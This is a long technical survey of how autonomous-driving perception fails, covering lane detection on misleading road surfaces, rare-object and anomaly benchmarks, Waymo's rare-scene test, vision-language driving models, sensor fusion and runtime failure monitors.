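For *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 94 scenes in a driving simulator to compare clean roads with roads that had a misleading feature, such as a repair seam, tyre marks, the shadow of a fence or a streetlight's reflection on wet asphalt. They trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 clean images and tested them on 50,292 other images. The misleading features lowered F1 scores by 10.5 points on average. Reflections and shadows each lowered them by about 13 points, traffic that hid the lines by about 7, and road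 damage, including cracks, seams and tyre marks, by only about 4. Severity mattered more than type, as scores fell by 7 points with the mildest versions and 34 with the most severe.

Zhang and colleagues then let openpilot steer through some of the scenes at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). In the road-damage scenes it moved more than 0.285 metres off course within 2.5 seconds in 92 per cent of frames, and in one scene tyre marks led it into a wall. A shift of 0.285 metres would leave a car inside a 3.6-metre lane, so the 92 per cent is not a rate of lane departures. LMDrive, a driving model that combines images with language, exceeded the same limit in 77.5 per cent of cases with the misleading features and 11.25 per cent without them. A shadow or a seam was often enough to mislead it, although some in the industry expect models of this kind to reason through odd scenes.

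The researchers also ran small robot cars on a table-top road. One completed 32 of 40 runs on a clean surface but only 9 of 40 with added shadows or damaged patches. It travelled at 0.2 metres per second and chose between three steering commands, so the result is weak evidence about real cars.

*HG-Lane* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to turn ordinary CULane images into snow, rain, fog, dusk and night scenes with the lanes in the same places. A detector developed on 4,000 ordinary images scored 46 in snow. Using 24,000 ordinary images raised the snow score only to 52 and lowered the night score from 70 to 63. Using 24,000 images spread across ordinary scenes and the five generated conditions raised the snow score to 85.

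This suggests that driving more ordinary miles does little to help a car handle rare conditions. The score of 85 would probably be lower in real snow, though, because the same generator made the snow for both training and testing, and Zhao and colleagues designed it to preserve the lane lines, which real snow often covers. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) tested 31 models that build lane maps, using simulated camera and lidar problems, and found that snow was a major cause of errors because it made the road's features unrecognisable.

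### Real paint and production cars

Tests with real cars and real paint are harder to compare. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviews them in a study of lane keeping assist, a driver-assistance feature that steers a drifting car back towards its lane. Standards set minimum requirements for it, but there is no generally accepted procedure for testing it more fully. Studies on tracks and instrumented roads have found that detection depends on the marking's contrast and retroreflectivity, and on rain. Other programmes have staged drives past worn markings and disappearing shoulders in rain and snow.

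Contrast compares the marking with the road around it:

contrast ratio = brightness of the marking / brightness of the road surface

White paint in good condition can still have low contrast, for instance on pale concrete. *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure* (2024) proposes using low contrast to predict where driver assistance will fail. Retroreflectivity measures how much headlight light a marking sends back towards the car, which matters most at night. A film of water reduces retroreflectivity by reflecting the light away, so a line that is clear on a dry night may be almost invisible when the road is wet.

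Line width should matter too, because a distant line covers very few pixels. The camera in Zhang and colleagues' simulator takes images 1,280 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view. In these images, an object w metres wide at a distance of x metres covers about 640w/x pixels. At 50 metres, a line 10 centimetres wide covers 1.3 pixels, and one 15 centimetres wide covers 1.9. How much the extra width improves detection depends on the camera and the software, so only a road test can measure it.

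Most of this research measures whether the car detects the line. *Silence Is Not Assurance* points out that these measurements don't show what alert, if any, the driver gets when detection fails. The alert may matter more than detection to a human supervisor, since the Mountain View driver got none before the crash.

### Why a good score may not keep the car in its lane

In the simulator tests, a detected point counted as correct if it was within 20 pixels of the true line. With the same camera, an error of p pixels at a distance of x metres becomes:

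sideways error = x × p / 640

Twenty pixels corresponds to 0.31 metres at 10 metres ahead, but 1.25 metres at 40 metres ahead. For comparison, a car in the centre of a 3.6-metre highway lane touches the line after drifting 0.735 metres, according to *WIP*, a 2022 work-in-progress workshop paper by Sato and Chen.

Suppose a bright seam shifts the whole detected lane 8 pixels to the left. Every point is still well within tolerance, so the model gets a perfect score. But the shift turns the detected lane by 8/640 = 0.0125 radians, or about 0.7 degrees. If the car follows that direction, it drifts sideways at 0.0125 times its speed. At 108 km/h (30 metres per second), it drifts 0.375 metres per second and touches the line after two seconds. At 50 km/h, it takes just over four seconds. This is a worst case, because the software remeasures the lane many times a second, and a correct measurement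 of the paint close to the car would steer it back. Random errors largely cancel out over these measurements, so an error that persists from frame to frame is more dangerous.

A model can also lose points without steering badly. If it places the left line 25 pixels too far left and the right line 25 pixels too far right, both lines are wrong, but the midpoint that the car follows is correct. The score also gives every line equal weight. Sato and Chen give the example of a model that misses the left line of the car's own lane but finds the next line further left. Its accuracy would be the same if it had missed the outer line, but the car may mistake the outer line for the left edge of its own lane and steer left. Tesla's engineers suggested a similar error as one explanation for the Mountain View crash.

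Sato and Chen used four models to steer a simulated car through 100 one-second highway clips and recorded the car's largest distance from the lane centre in each clip. They repeated the test with road surfaces altered to mislead the software. The table gives the average results, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | F1, ordinary road | Distance from centre | F1, altered road | Distance from centre |
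|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN (segmentation) | 0.84 | 0.21 m | 0.31 | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast (row by row) | 0.81 | 0.18 m | 0.21 | 0.58 m |
| LaneATT (anchor-based) | 0.75 | 0.21 m | 0.14 | 0.72 m |
| PolyLaneNet (curve fitting) | 0.50 | 0.20 m | 0.13 | 0.38 m |

On ordinary roads, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.84, but their distances from the lane centre differed by only 3 centimetres. On the altered roads, PolyLaneNet had the lowest F1 but stayed closest to the centre. It may have done so because it can only draw simple curves, not the strongly bent lines that SCNN sometimes produced.

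Sato and Chen also compared accuracy with distance from the centre in each clip. On ordinary roads the correlations were between −0.55 and −0.65. Because distance from the centre is an error, these negative correlations mean that the car drove better in the clips where the model scored higher. Sato and Chen drew the opposite conclusion, that higher benchmark scores may go with worse driving. On the altered roads the correlations were between −0.28 and 0.08, so the score barely predicted how well the car drove.

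The ranking of the models also depended on their training. All four had first been trained on highway images from another dataset. After extra training on scenes like those in the test, PolyLaneNet had both the highest F1 on ordinary roads (0.86) and the smallest distance from the centre (0.13 metres), and on altered roads it no longer had a clear lead over SCNN. Benchmark scores therefore seem most misleading on roads unlike those in a car's training data, where edge cases are also most likely. *LSM* (2024), which proposes a safety measure for lane detection, likewise found that ordinary scores reflect safety in most scenes but can mislead in some.

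In the workshop paper, the same four models steered through 20 recordings of ordinary highway driving. Sato and Chen counted a failure if the car strayed more than 0.735 metres from the human driver's path. SCNN, which had the highest published accuracy (96.5 per cent), failed in six drives (30 per cent), while PolyLaneNet, which had the lowest (88.6 per cent), failed in one (5 per cent). With so few failures, chance could explain much of the gap. Some of the failures came from the simplified model of the car's motion and from human drivers who did not keep to the centre.

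Openpilot steers using both the lane lines it detects and a path its network predicts for the car, and it gives the path more weight when its confidence in the lines falls, according to *WIP*, a 2021 workshop paper by Liang, Jiao and colleagues. On an altered road in simulation, confidence in both lines dropped before the car began to drift. But the predicted path also bent the wrong way, and the car moved more than a metre sideways. The path failed along with the lane lines because the same network produced both from the same images.

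### Better software or better markings

Better software can help every car that receives the update, on any road, without waiting for a road crew. The CULane results show gains wherever some trace of the line remains. *SparseLaneSTP* (2026) combines earlier frames with knowledge of how roads are built. It beat the other models in all eleven kinds of scene in the paper's own dataset, with its largest lead on curves and a smaller one in snow.

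Lidar and stored maps can help when a camera cannot detect lane markings reliably. *Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information* (2022) describes drives on an Austrian test track at sunset, with the sun straight ahead. Lidar detected the markings by how strongly they reflected its pulses, in conditions where a camera alone had difficulty. A stored map can supply the lane when paint has worn away or lies under snow, if the map is up to date and the car can locate itself precisely.

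Better markings help human drivers and cars of every make, including old ones that no longer get updates. A road authority can repaint faded lines, choose paint that contrasts with the surface, and completely remove old lines, since software may be unable to tell from the image alone which lines to follow. *SnowyLane* (2025) locates lanes on snow-covered rural roads using delineators, which are roadside posts of standardised size and position. This works only where an authority has installed the posts and keeps them in place.

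Road authorities can't keep all lane markings in perfect condition, so manufacturers must design for the worst markings their cars will meet. Authorities can at least start by maintaining the markings at places where crashes have recurred, such as the Mountain View gore.

Fresh paint and a better lane detector would not keep a car out of a coned-off lane, because both make the closed lane easier to follow. Waymo's driverless cars have entered freeway closures with such lanes.

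## Tests of object recognition on rare objects and confusing scenes

To stay out of a coned-off lane, a car has to detect the cones and work out that they close the lane. The best software of 2026 scores above 95 out of 100 at detecting unfamiliar objects on the road in standard test photographs. Choosing the right response to a rare scene is harder. The best published result on Waymo's test of such scenes is about 8.1, on a scale from 4 to 10.

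### Why a detector mislabels or ignores a new object

Most object detectors choose from a list of classes, such as car, pedestrian and cyclist, that their developers fixed before training. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that a network trained this way cannot classify an object as "none of the known categories" and tends to be overconfident about objects missing from its training data.

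The overconfidence comes partly from the last step of the calculation. The network gives each class a raw score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

The probabilities over the listed classes always add up to 1. Suppose the only classes are car, pedestrian and cone, and a mattress on the road gets raw scores of −5, −8 and −8 respectively. All three scores are low because a mattress resembles none of these objects. The formula still gives a 91 per cent probability of a car, because only the differences between the scores matter. Raw scores of 3, 0 and 0 would give the same probabilities.

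A detector can also ignore the object, because many detectors have a "background" class or discard any box that scores low for every class. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that training usually treats unknown objects as background. If the training images contain mattresses that nobody labelled, the network learns to ignore mattresses.

Adding "mattress" to the list helps only if there are enough examples. Training reduces the average error:

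average error = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + … + fₙeₙ

Here f is each class's share of the examples and e is the network's error on that class. A class that makes up one example in 100,000 has almost no effect on the average, so the network can do badly on it and still have a very low average error.

Familiar objects also cause errors when they appear in unusual forms or combinations. An overturned truck has few of the features that a detector uses to identify trucks. People and bicycles are both common sights, but Uber's software in Tempe kept changing its classification of the woman it hit, who was pushing a bicycle.

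Bad weather and poor images remove some of the information a model needs to recognise objects. WildDash, a benchmark of difficult road images, lists how much each visual hazard lowers a combined score for outlining and labelling what is in the image. For two versions of one older model, windscreen problems cut the score by 39 per cent, underexposure by 24 and 28 per cent, and particles in the air by 22 and 42 per cent. Occlusion, where one object partly hides another, cut it by only 5 or 6 per cent, but that is an average over whole images and a poor guide to whether the model would recognise a child half hidden by a parked van.

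### Recognising an object but missing its meaning

Software can detect and name everything in a scene correctly and still respond wrongly. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a traffic cone, which is harmless at the roadside but a hazard in the lane. Because the label "cone" is correct in both places, the software has to use the cone's position to judge whether it is a hazard.

A flooded lane can look much like a wet one, and a camera does not measure how deep the water is. Software can therefore label the lane "road" correctly and still miss that the water is too deep to drive through. Chan and colleagues' obstacle photographs hardly test for this error. Their obstacles are solid things such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and the labelling rules treat patches of drivable road that merely look different as free of obstacles.

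The meaning of an officer's hand signal depends on who is giving it, which drivers it addresses and how the arm moves. A detector can label the officer "pedestrian" with full confidence while the car follows the green light instead of the officer. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a simple baseline model for Waymo's test of rare scenes. The model uses only the current camera images, which don't record movement, so it has no direct way to distinguish a raised hand from one in mid-wave.

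### Finding obstacles without naming them

One remedy for the fixed list is to look for anything that does not belong to a familiar class. Chan and colleagues' benchmark tests this with two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 photographs containing 26 types of unfamiliar object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track has 327 photographs with 31 types of object on the road ahead. Developers usually train their software on Cityscapes, a set of European street scenes with 19 classes, and submit their results to a server because the test labels are secret.

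The software gives every pixel an anomaly score. Average precision (AP) measures how well these scores separate the labelled objects from everything else, on a scale up to 100. The false-positive rate in the table is the percentage of normal pixels that the software wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous ones. LARAD has the highest AP for anomalies. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) describes the method with the highest AP for obstacles.

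| Method | Anomaly AP | False positives | Obstacle AP | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD (2024) | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |
| SAFe (2026) | 95.9 | 4.1 | 95.5 | 0.04 |

SAFe learns which image features are typical of each familiar class and flags features that are improbable for all of them. A second model groups the flagged pixels into objects and clears flags on areas it identifies as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. This removes many false alarms, but if the second model misclassified floodwater as road, it would clear that flag too.

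The top scores on these photographs leave little room for improvement, but they fall sharply under stricter conditions. Missing a small object lowers these scores only slightly, because large objects cover far more pixels. *OoDIS* (2024) uses the same photographs but requires the software to pick out each object separately, such as a deer or a cardboard box. On this harder test, SAFe's AP for road obstacles is 41.7 instead of 95.5. Delić and colleagues also tested SAFe on ISSU, a newer and larger benchmark. After training on Cityscapes, it scored 28.7 for general anomalies on one part of ISSU, but 85.8 for obstacles on the road.

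Most obstacle tests also ignore everything outside the road. When de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) scored the whole image in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, the average precision of a version of PixOOD fell from 87.5 to 0.2 because of its many false alarms off the road. A car could discard those alarms only if it could locate the road, and conflicting markings or a closed lane make that location uncertain.

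Speed also limits the use of these methods in cars. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 108 km/h travels 231 metres in that time. De Martino and colleagues sped PixOOD up to 75 images a second on a small computer suited to vehicles, but on images 640 pixels wide. The AP of 87.5 came from images 2,048 pixels wide. An obstacle 16 pixels wide in the larger image is only 5 pixels wide in the smaller one.

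### Rare objects in ordinary driving data

CODA tests ordinary detectors on rare objects that test cars encountered. Li and colleagues chose 1,500 scenes from three driving datasets and labelled 5,937 objects that blocked the car's path or were about to. More than 90 per cent belonged to classes that common datasets leave out, and most were traffic cones or barriers.

The best standard detector in 2022 reached an average recall of 12.8 per cent, compared with 40.4 per cent on its usual dataset. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict rules about how closely the detector's box must fit the object. When the box had to overlap the object by only 50 per cent, the same detector found 23 per cent of objects. Recall also fell by more than 21 percentage points on average for familiar classes such as cars and pedestrians. Newer detectors would probably do better.

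Li and colleagues had also developed a way to find obstacles by their shape in lidar data. The method removes points at ground level, groups the remaining points into objects by position, then uses the camera image to discard buildings, vegetation and familiar road users. They tested it against a standard detector on scenes they had selected without using the method. It found 44.9 per cent of the large rare objects, compared with 8.3 per cent for the standard detector.

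This is strong evidence that a car can detect an object without knowing its class. But recall does not count false alarms, which would make the car stop unnecessarily. Removing the ground also removes anything flat, including floodwater, and could remove part of a person lying on the road, like the pedestrian in the Cruise crash.

### Waymo's test of rare scenes

Waymo's dataset tests how a car plans to respond to a scene rather than how it labels what it sees. Xu and colleagues used rules and a language model to search 6.4 million miles of driving logs for road closures, uniformed people directing traffic, flooded roads, debris and other rare scenes. Waymo (2025) mentions roadworks during a marathon and people falling off scooters. The search kept 0.1 per cent of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, leaving 0.03 per cent, or roughly one mile in 3,100. The published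 dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, each filmed by eight cameras.

The software receives the images, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight, and it plans a path for the next five seconds. Trained raters have already scored three possible paths for the same moment. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. If the software's path stays close enough to a rated path, it gets that path's score. Otherwise the score shrinks with distance:

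score = s × 0.1^(d − 1), for d > 1

Here s is the raters' score and d is the deviation divided by the permitted deviation. At about 40 km/h or more, the permitted sideways deviation is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. The final score uses the software's best match among the three paths and cannot fall below 4.

Because of that minimum, a car that turns right where it should turn left still gets 4 points. Such failures can be hard to detect from an average score. A model that scores 8.1 in every scene has the same average as one that scores 9 in 82 per cent of scenes and 4 in 18 per cent. The tolerance is also wide for a coned-off lane. A deviation of 1.8 metres is half the width of a 3.6-metre lane, so a path that clips the cones could still earn full marks.

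Waymo ran no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges*. The table shows selected results on the hidden test scenes.

| Model | Uses language | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory (2025) | No | 7.54 |
| Poutine (2025) | Yes | 7.99 |
| DriveMA (2026) | Yes | 8.08 |
| GGDriver (2026) | No | 8.11 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted reasoning (2026) | Yes | 8.14 |

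Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *GGDriver* that their model scores higher on construction scenes (8.77) than on scenes with cyclists (7.85). But the construction category mixes lane closures, rough surfaces and people directing traffic, so a good average does not show that a model obeys hand signals. The lowest scores come from "Spotlight" scenes, which Waymo's staff picked by hand because they were difficult. *DriveMA* (2026) reports a score of 7.25 for its smaller model on these scenes, the best result in its comparison.

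### More examples, real and simulated

Driving more miles is an inefficient way to find rare scenes. Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1 per cent of the data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew, so Motional built a system to search its recordings for useful data. Even well-chosen examples can improve a model only slightly. When Xu and colleagues trained their baseline model on Waymo's rare scenes, its score on a separate set of such scenes rose from 7.14 to 7.22. Giving the model more camera views added another 0.08.

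Developers also create rare scenes artificially, often by pasting objects from other photographs into street scenes. Mu and colleagues argue that this teaches software to detect unusual textures instead of misplaced objects. They made more than 6,000 training images by placing objects that normally stand beside the road onto its surface.

LARAD, the detector they trained partly on these images, has the best anomaly score in the table above, but it does worse at finding small, isolated obstacles. On another benchmark with many such obstacles, it scored 77.8 AP, compared with 93.6 for PixOOD. Mu and colleagues attribute the gap to LARAD's reliance on scene layout.

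### Models that reason about a scene in words

A vision-language model processes images and text together. It is trained on a huge range of both, so it may be able to interpret a scene that never appeared in its driving data. Its simplest use is to help a detector recognize what is normal. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that linking image features to language raised an existing detector's score by 6.4 points on Chan and colleagues' anomaly photographs, mainly by reducing false alarms on ordinary background.

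Other models write out their reasoning and then plan a path. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) studies one of them, Alpamayo 1.5. When the written reasoning is wrong, the plan often is too. In one simulated scene, the model wrote that it should make a lane change that was not possible, and its planned path followed the text. Seo and Joa cite earlier work in which fewer than half of a driving model's written explanations matched the scene.

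Their remedy is to adjust how strongly the text influences each step of the plan:

step = step without text + w × (step with text − step without text)

At w = 0 the model ignores its written reasoning, and at w = 1 it uses it as usual. A small controller chooses w at each step. In 300 simulated scenes, the car completed 243 without causing a crash or leaving the road when it ignored the reasoning, 252 when it used the reasoning as usual, and 262 with the controller. It caused 21, 13 and 7 crashes, respectively. Reasoning in words therefore seems to help overall, but Seo and Joa ran each scene only once per setting, so chance could explain part of the difference.

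Waymo's test gives weaker support for using language. GGDriver, a small model that doesn't use language, scored higher than all the language models Sun and colleagues compared it with. It first sketches several possible paths from a coarse view of the scene, then examines the full-resolution image along each path before choosing one. It scored only 0.025 below Alpamayo 1.5. But Alpamayo's developers had trained it for a different vehicle with different cameras, and Seo and Joa did not retrain it for Waymo's. This suggests Alpamayo's abilities carry over to new conditions.

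The delay need not be long. *MindVLA-U1* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 16 frames a second for a vision-language model with around a billion parameters, compared with about 18 for a model of similar size without language. MindVLA-U1 can also skip the written text when speed matters more.

### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which data to use when their readings conflict with the cameras'. Waymo and most other robotaxi companies combine cameras, lidar and radar, because the sensors fail in different conditions.

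Both arguments describe a real effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera and a lidar each miss 1 hazard in 100 and each raise a false alarm in 1 clear scene in 1,000, and that their errors are unrelated. The results depend on how the car treats a disagreement:

| Rule | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Brake if either sensor reports a hazard | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
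| Brake only if both report a hazard | 2 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Adding a sensor can thus make either kind of error worse if the software combines the readings by a crude rule. Better software weights each sensor according to the conditions, for example relying less on the camera in darkness and less on lidar in heavy rain. This helps less when fog or spray degrades both at once. But removing the lidar would leave the camera's errors in place and take away the disagreement between sensors that could have revealed them.

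Extra sensors can also cause practical problems, such as the radar conflict on Uber's test car. But lidar has found lane markings in low sun, and it has found large rare objects that a standard camera detector missed. Crashes of Teslas in poor visibility have also led to a federal investigation.

The fairest test would compare the same car and software with and without lidar, but none of this evidence comes from such a test. Waymo's benchmark cannot show whether lidar helps because the dataset contains only camera images. Comparing the crash rates of Teslas and Waymos would not isolate the effect of the sensors either, since the cars also differ in software, maps, routes and human supervision.

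The evidence favours using extra sensors to detect obstacles, especially in darkness or glare. They help much less with interpreting a scene, such as judging whether a row of cones closes a lane.

### Whether a higher score means fewer crashes

A car's crash rate in rare scenes depends on three quantities for each type of scene:

crashes per mile = sum over scene types of (scenes per mile × chance of a wrong response × chance that the wrong response causes a crash)

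Benchmarks give a rough measure of how likely a system is to respond wrongly to a rare or confusing scene. They are a poor guide to how often such scenes occur, because researchers choose which ones to include. Waymo's figure of 0.03 per cent comes closest to measuring that frequency, but it counts miles that matched the company's search rules, including many that its cars may handle well. The search also relied on labels that Waymo's own software produced, so it may have missed hazards that the software failed to detect.

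A better planned path doesn't always prevent crashes either. In most of these tests, the software plans from a recording and never has to deal with the results of its own driving. In Seo and Joa's simulations, Alpamayo 1.5's plans came about 3 per cent closer to the recorded drives when it ignored its written reasoning. But when the simulated car followed its own plans, ignoring the reasoning increased the crashes it caused from 13 to 21.

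Comparisons with human drivers also need care. Huang and colleagues state that MindVLA-U1 surpasses experienced human drivers, based on its score of 8.20 against 8.13 for the recorded drives. But Xu and colleagues say that the recordings mix manual and automated driving, so Waymo's software may have been driving in some of the "human" recordings. Seo and Joa list a version of MindVLA-U1 at only 7.87 on the hidden test scenes.

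The benchmarks are also too small to confirm the reliability that the industry wants. Russell Ong of iMerit told Tech Brew that many traditional carmakers have learned that the bar is closer to 99.997 per cent than to 99.9. A car would have to handle about 100,000 independent scenes without failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it meets the higher bar of 3 failures in 100,000. Waymo's test set has 1,505 scenes, so a perfect result would show only that the car fails in fewer than about 1 in 500.

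## Whether a car can tell that its own perception is failing

No benchmark can show that a car will handle every rare scene, so the car also needs a runtime monitor to detect failures during the drive. Some recent monitors catch more than 90 per cent of failures in simulation, but results from real roads are closer to a third or a half. Monitors do worst when every component makes the same error with high confidence, as can happen in the coned-off lane.

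### Low confidence and disagreement

The simplest monitor uses the confidence score that the perception system already assigns to each object or lane line, and raises an alarm when the score drops. This works only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 80 per cent of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers run the network on labelled images left out of its training, measure how often detections with each score are correct, and replace the raw score with that frequency.

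Calibrated confidence catches a gradual loss of evidence, such as a fading line or a distant car in rain, but not an object that the detector never finds. Such a miss "leaves no trace at run time" (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*) because there is no bounding box to score. Recalibration doesn't improve the detector itself. Taylor and colleagues cite work on foggy street scenes in which recalibration corrected the scores but the detector still placed objects less accurately.

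*Silence Is Not Assurance* tested the displays that show drivers whether a production car detects the lane. It covers 39,800 seconds of difficult real driving in 13 Toyota, Lexus, Hyundai and Honda models. Nobody can label the correct answer for every second, so the study compared the display with openpilot's confidence in the same lane lines and with the driver's steering. It then estimated how often each signal was right from the pattern of agreement among them.

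The display showed "not detected" in 47 per cent of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive, and in 16 per cent of the other seconds. In half of the periods when openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the display never changed. The one Honda model did much better, at 79 and 2 per cent, so part of the problem may be how manufacturers design the display.

A car can check its perception without relying on any one model's score by comparing the outputs of several models. A deep ensemble does this with copies of the same network, each trained from a different random starting point and run on every image. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because it uses one network, run several times with random parts switched off. If the outputs place the same lane line a metre apart, the training data did not determine its position.

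Copies trained on the same data also tend to make the same errors, which disagreement cannot reveal. Suppose that each copy's error averages zero over many scenes and has variance σ², and that the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. Then:

expected variance between copies = σ² × (1 − ρ)

When the correlation between the copies' errors is ρ = 0.9, only a tenth of the error variance shows up as disagreement. Every copy has learned to follow painted lane lines, so in the coned-off lane the copies may agree almost perfectly on the wrong path.

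*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ensembles and dropout with a small network trained to predict whether a planned path would cause a collision. The network uses the planner's internal data and the position of the planned path relative to the predicted paths of other road users. On real recordings, it separated dangerous plans from safe ones better than either method did for all four planners. But it depends on the planner's own picture of the scene, so its risk estimate may leave out any road user missing from that picture.

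### Unfamiliar scenes

A monitor can also measure how unlike the training data a scene is. Engineers run the network on its training images, record its internal activations and fit a statistical model of which combinations are common. During the drive, the monitor calculates:

unfamiliarity = −log p(activations)

A rare combination has a low probability p, so its score is high. The score can flag heavy snow or a damaged camera even when the network is confident. It also flags harmless but unusual scenes, and it misses errors in scenes that look ordinary, such as a coned-off lane, which consists mostly of familiar asphalt, paint and cones.

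*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) uses AUROC to measure how well unfamiliarity predicts errors. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.53 for VAD, an end-to-end planner, and 0.64 to 0.73 for LaneSegNet, which maps lanes.

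Monitors trained on examples of failure did better, even without access to the network's activations. One that used VAD's planned path, the car's motion and the driving command scored 0.90. Another scored 0.825 using only properties of the lanes LaneSegNet produced, including their curvature and whether their width stayed constant. A width check might have flagged the Mountain View gore, which kept widening.

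These scores can overstate how well a monitor works. At detecting plans that pointed more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's direction, the VAD monitor scored 0.92 overall but close to 0.5 within sharp curves. It had mostly learned that such errors are more common in turns than on straight roads. The LaneSegNet score excludes lanes that the software missed or falsely detected, because Advani and colleagues measured errors only for detected lanes that matched a real one.

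### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Take n labelled examples that the network did not train on and calculate its error on each.
2. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
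3. For each new scene, report every answer within q of the network's estimate.

With 999 lane images and α = 0.1, q is the 900th smallest error. If that error is 0.25 metres, the software reports a band extending 0.25 metres to each side of the estimated line. The guarantee is:

P(the band contains the true line) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new scene were equally likely to come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the smallest 900. The proof holds for any network, although a poor one produces wide bands.

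*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) widens or narrows the range around each object according to the detector's estimate of its own uncertainty. A monitor could raise an alarm when the range becomes too wide to plan a safe path, which would be impossible if the width were fixed.

Rare scenes break the exchangeability assumption because they do not come from the same mix as the calibration data. Taylor and colleagues used a related method to set a detector's confidence threshold so that it would miss at most 20 per cent of objects on average. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Recalibrating on night images brought the miss rate back within the limit, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false detections per image.

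Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all scenes. If one scene in 10,000 has a closed lane, the software can be wrong in every closed-lane scene and still meet a 90 per cent target. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes a related problem with medical images, where the guarantee failed when the mix of classes changed.

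Engineers can calibrate each type of scene separately, but the procedure needs at least 1/α − 1 examples of each type, where α is the allowed error rate. A 99.9 per cent guarantee for closed lanes would require at least 999 labelled closed lanes, typical of those the car will meet. Ries and colleagues met their target on CODA, the collection of rare-object scenes, after calibrating on other scenes from CODA. A manufacturer cannot calibrate this way for a type of scene that nobody has recorded.

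### Comparing sensors, maps and successive moments

A cross-check compares two sources that should agree, such as a camera and a lidar, or the detected lane and the stored map. It catches errors that affect only one of them. An accurate map that included the Mountain View gore would have contradicted the lane estimate there. A cross-check between the map and the paint would miss the error in the coned-off lane, because both are out of date in the same way.

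Sensors can also fail together, and *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) warns that engineers must model correlated degradation separately instead of assuming that sensors are independent. Combining sensors that rely on very different physics helps. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that uses sound to detect approaching vehicles that the cameras cannot yet see. It detected 88 per cent of them, on average 1.69 seconds before they came into view, with 107 false alarms per hour. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only about six minutes of recordings without a hazard.

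A check that needs less computing examines the same image twice. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) describes a small second network that judges whether each detected line is real. The software cuts out a strip of the image along the line, straightens it and passes it to the network. The network caught 90 to 99 per cent of false lines but also rejected 4 to 5 per cent of real ones. However, these false lines were created by altering the image to deceive the detector. The paint in a closed lane is real, so the network would probably accept it.

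Some driving models write out their reasoning, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses a language model to check whether that text matches the planned path. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.82 at finding mismatches. If the text describes a lane blocked by cones as open and the path goes into the cones, the two match, so the check doesn't flag the error.

A car can also check whether its detections stay consistent over time, because real objects don't vanish or turn into something else. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) wrote a rule that anything classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. In 100 difficult simulated runs, the detector broke the safety requirement 31 times, and their monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one run, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a tracked pedestrian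 for 12 frames.

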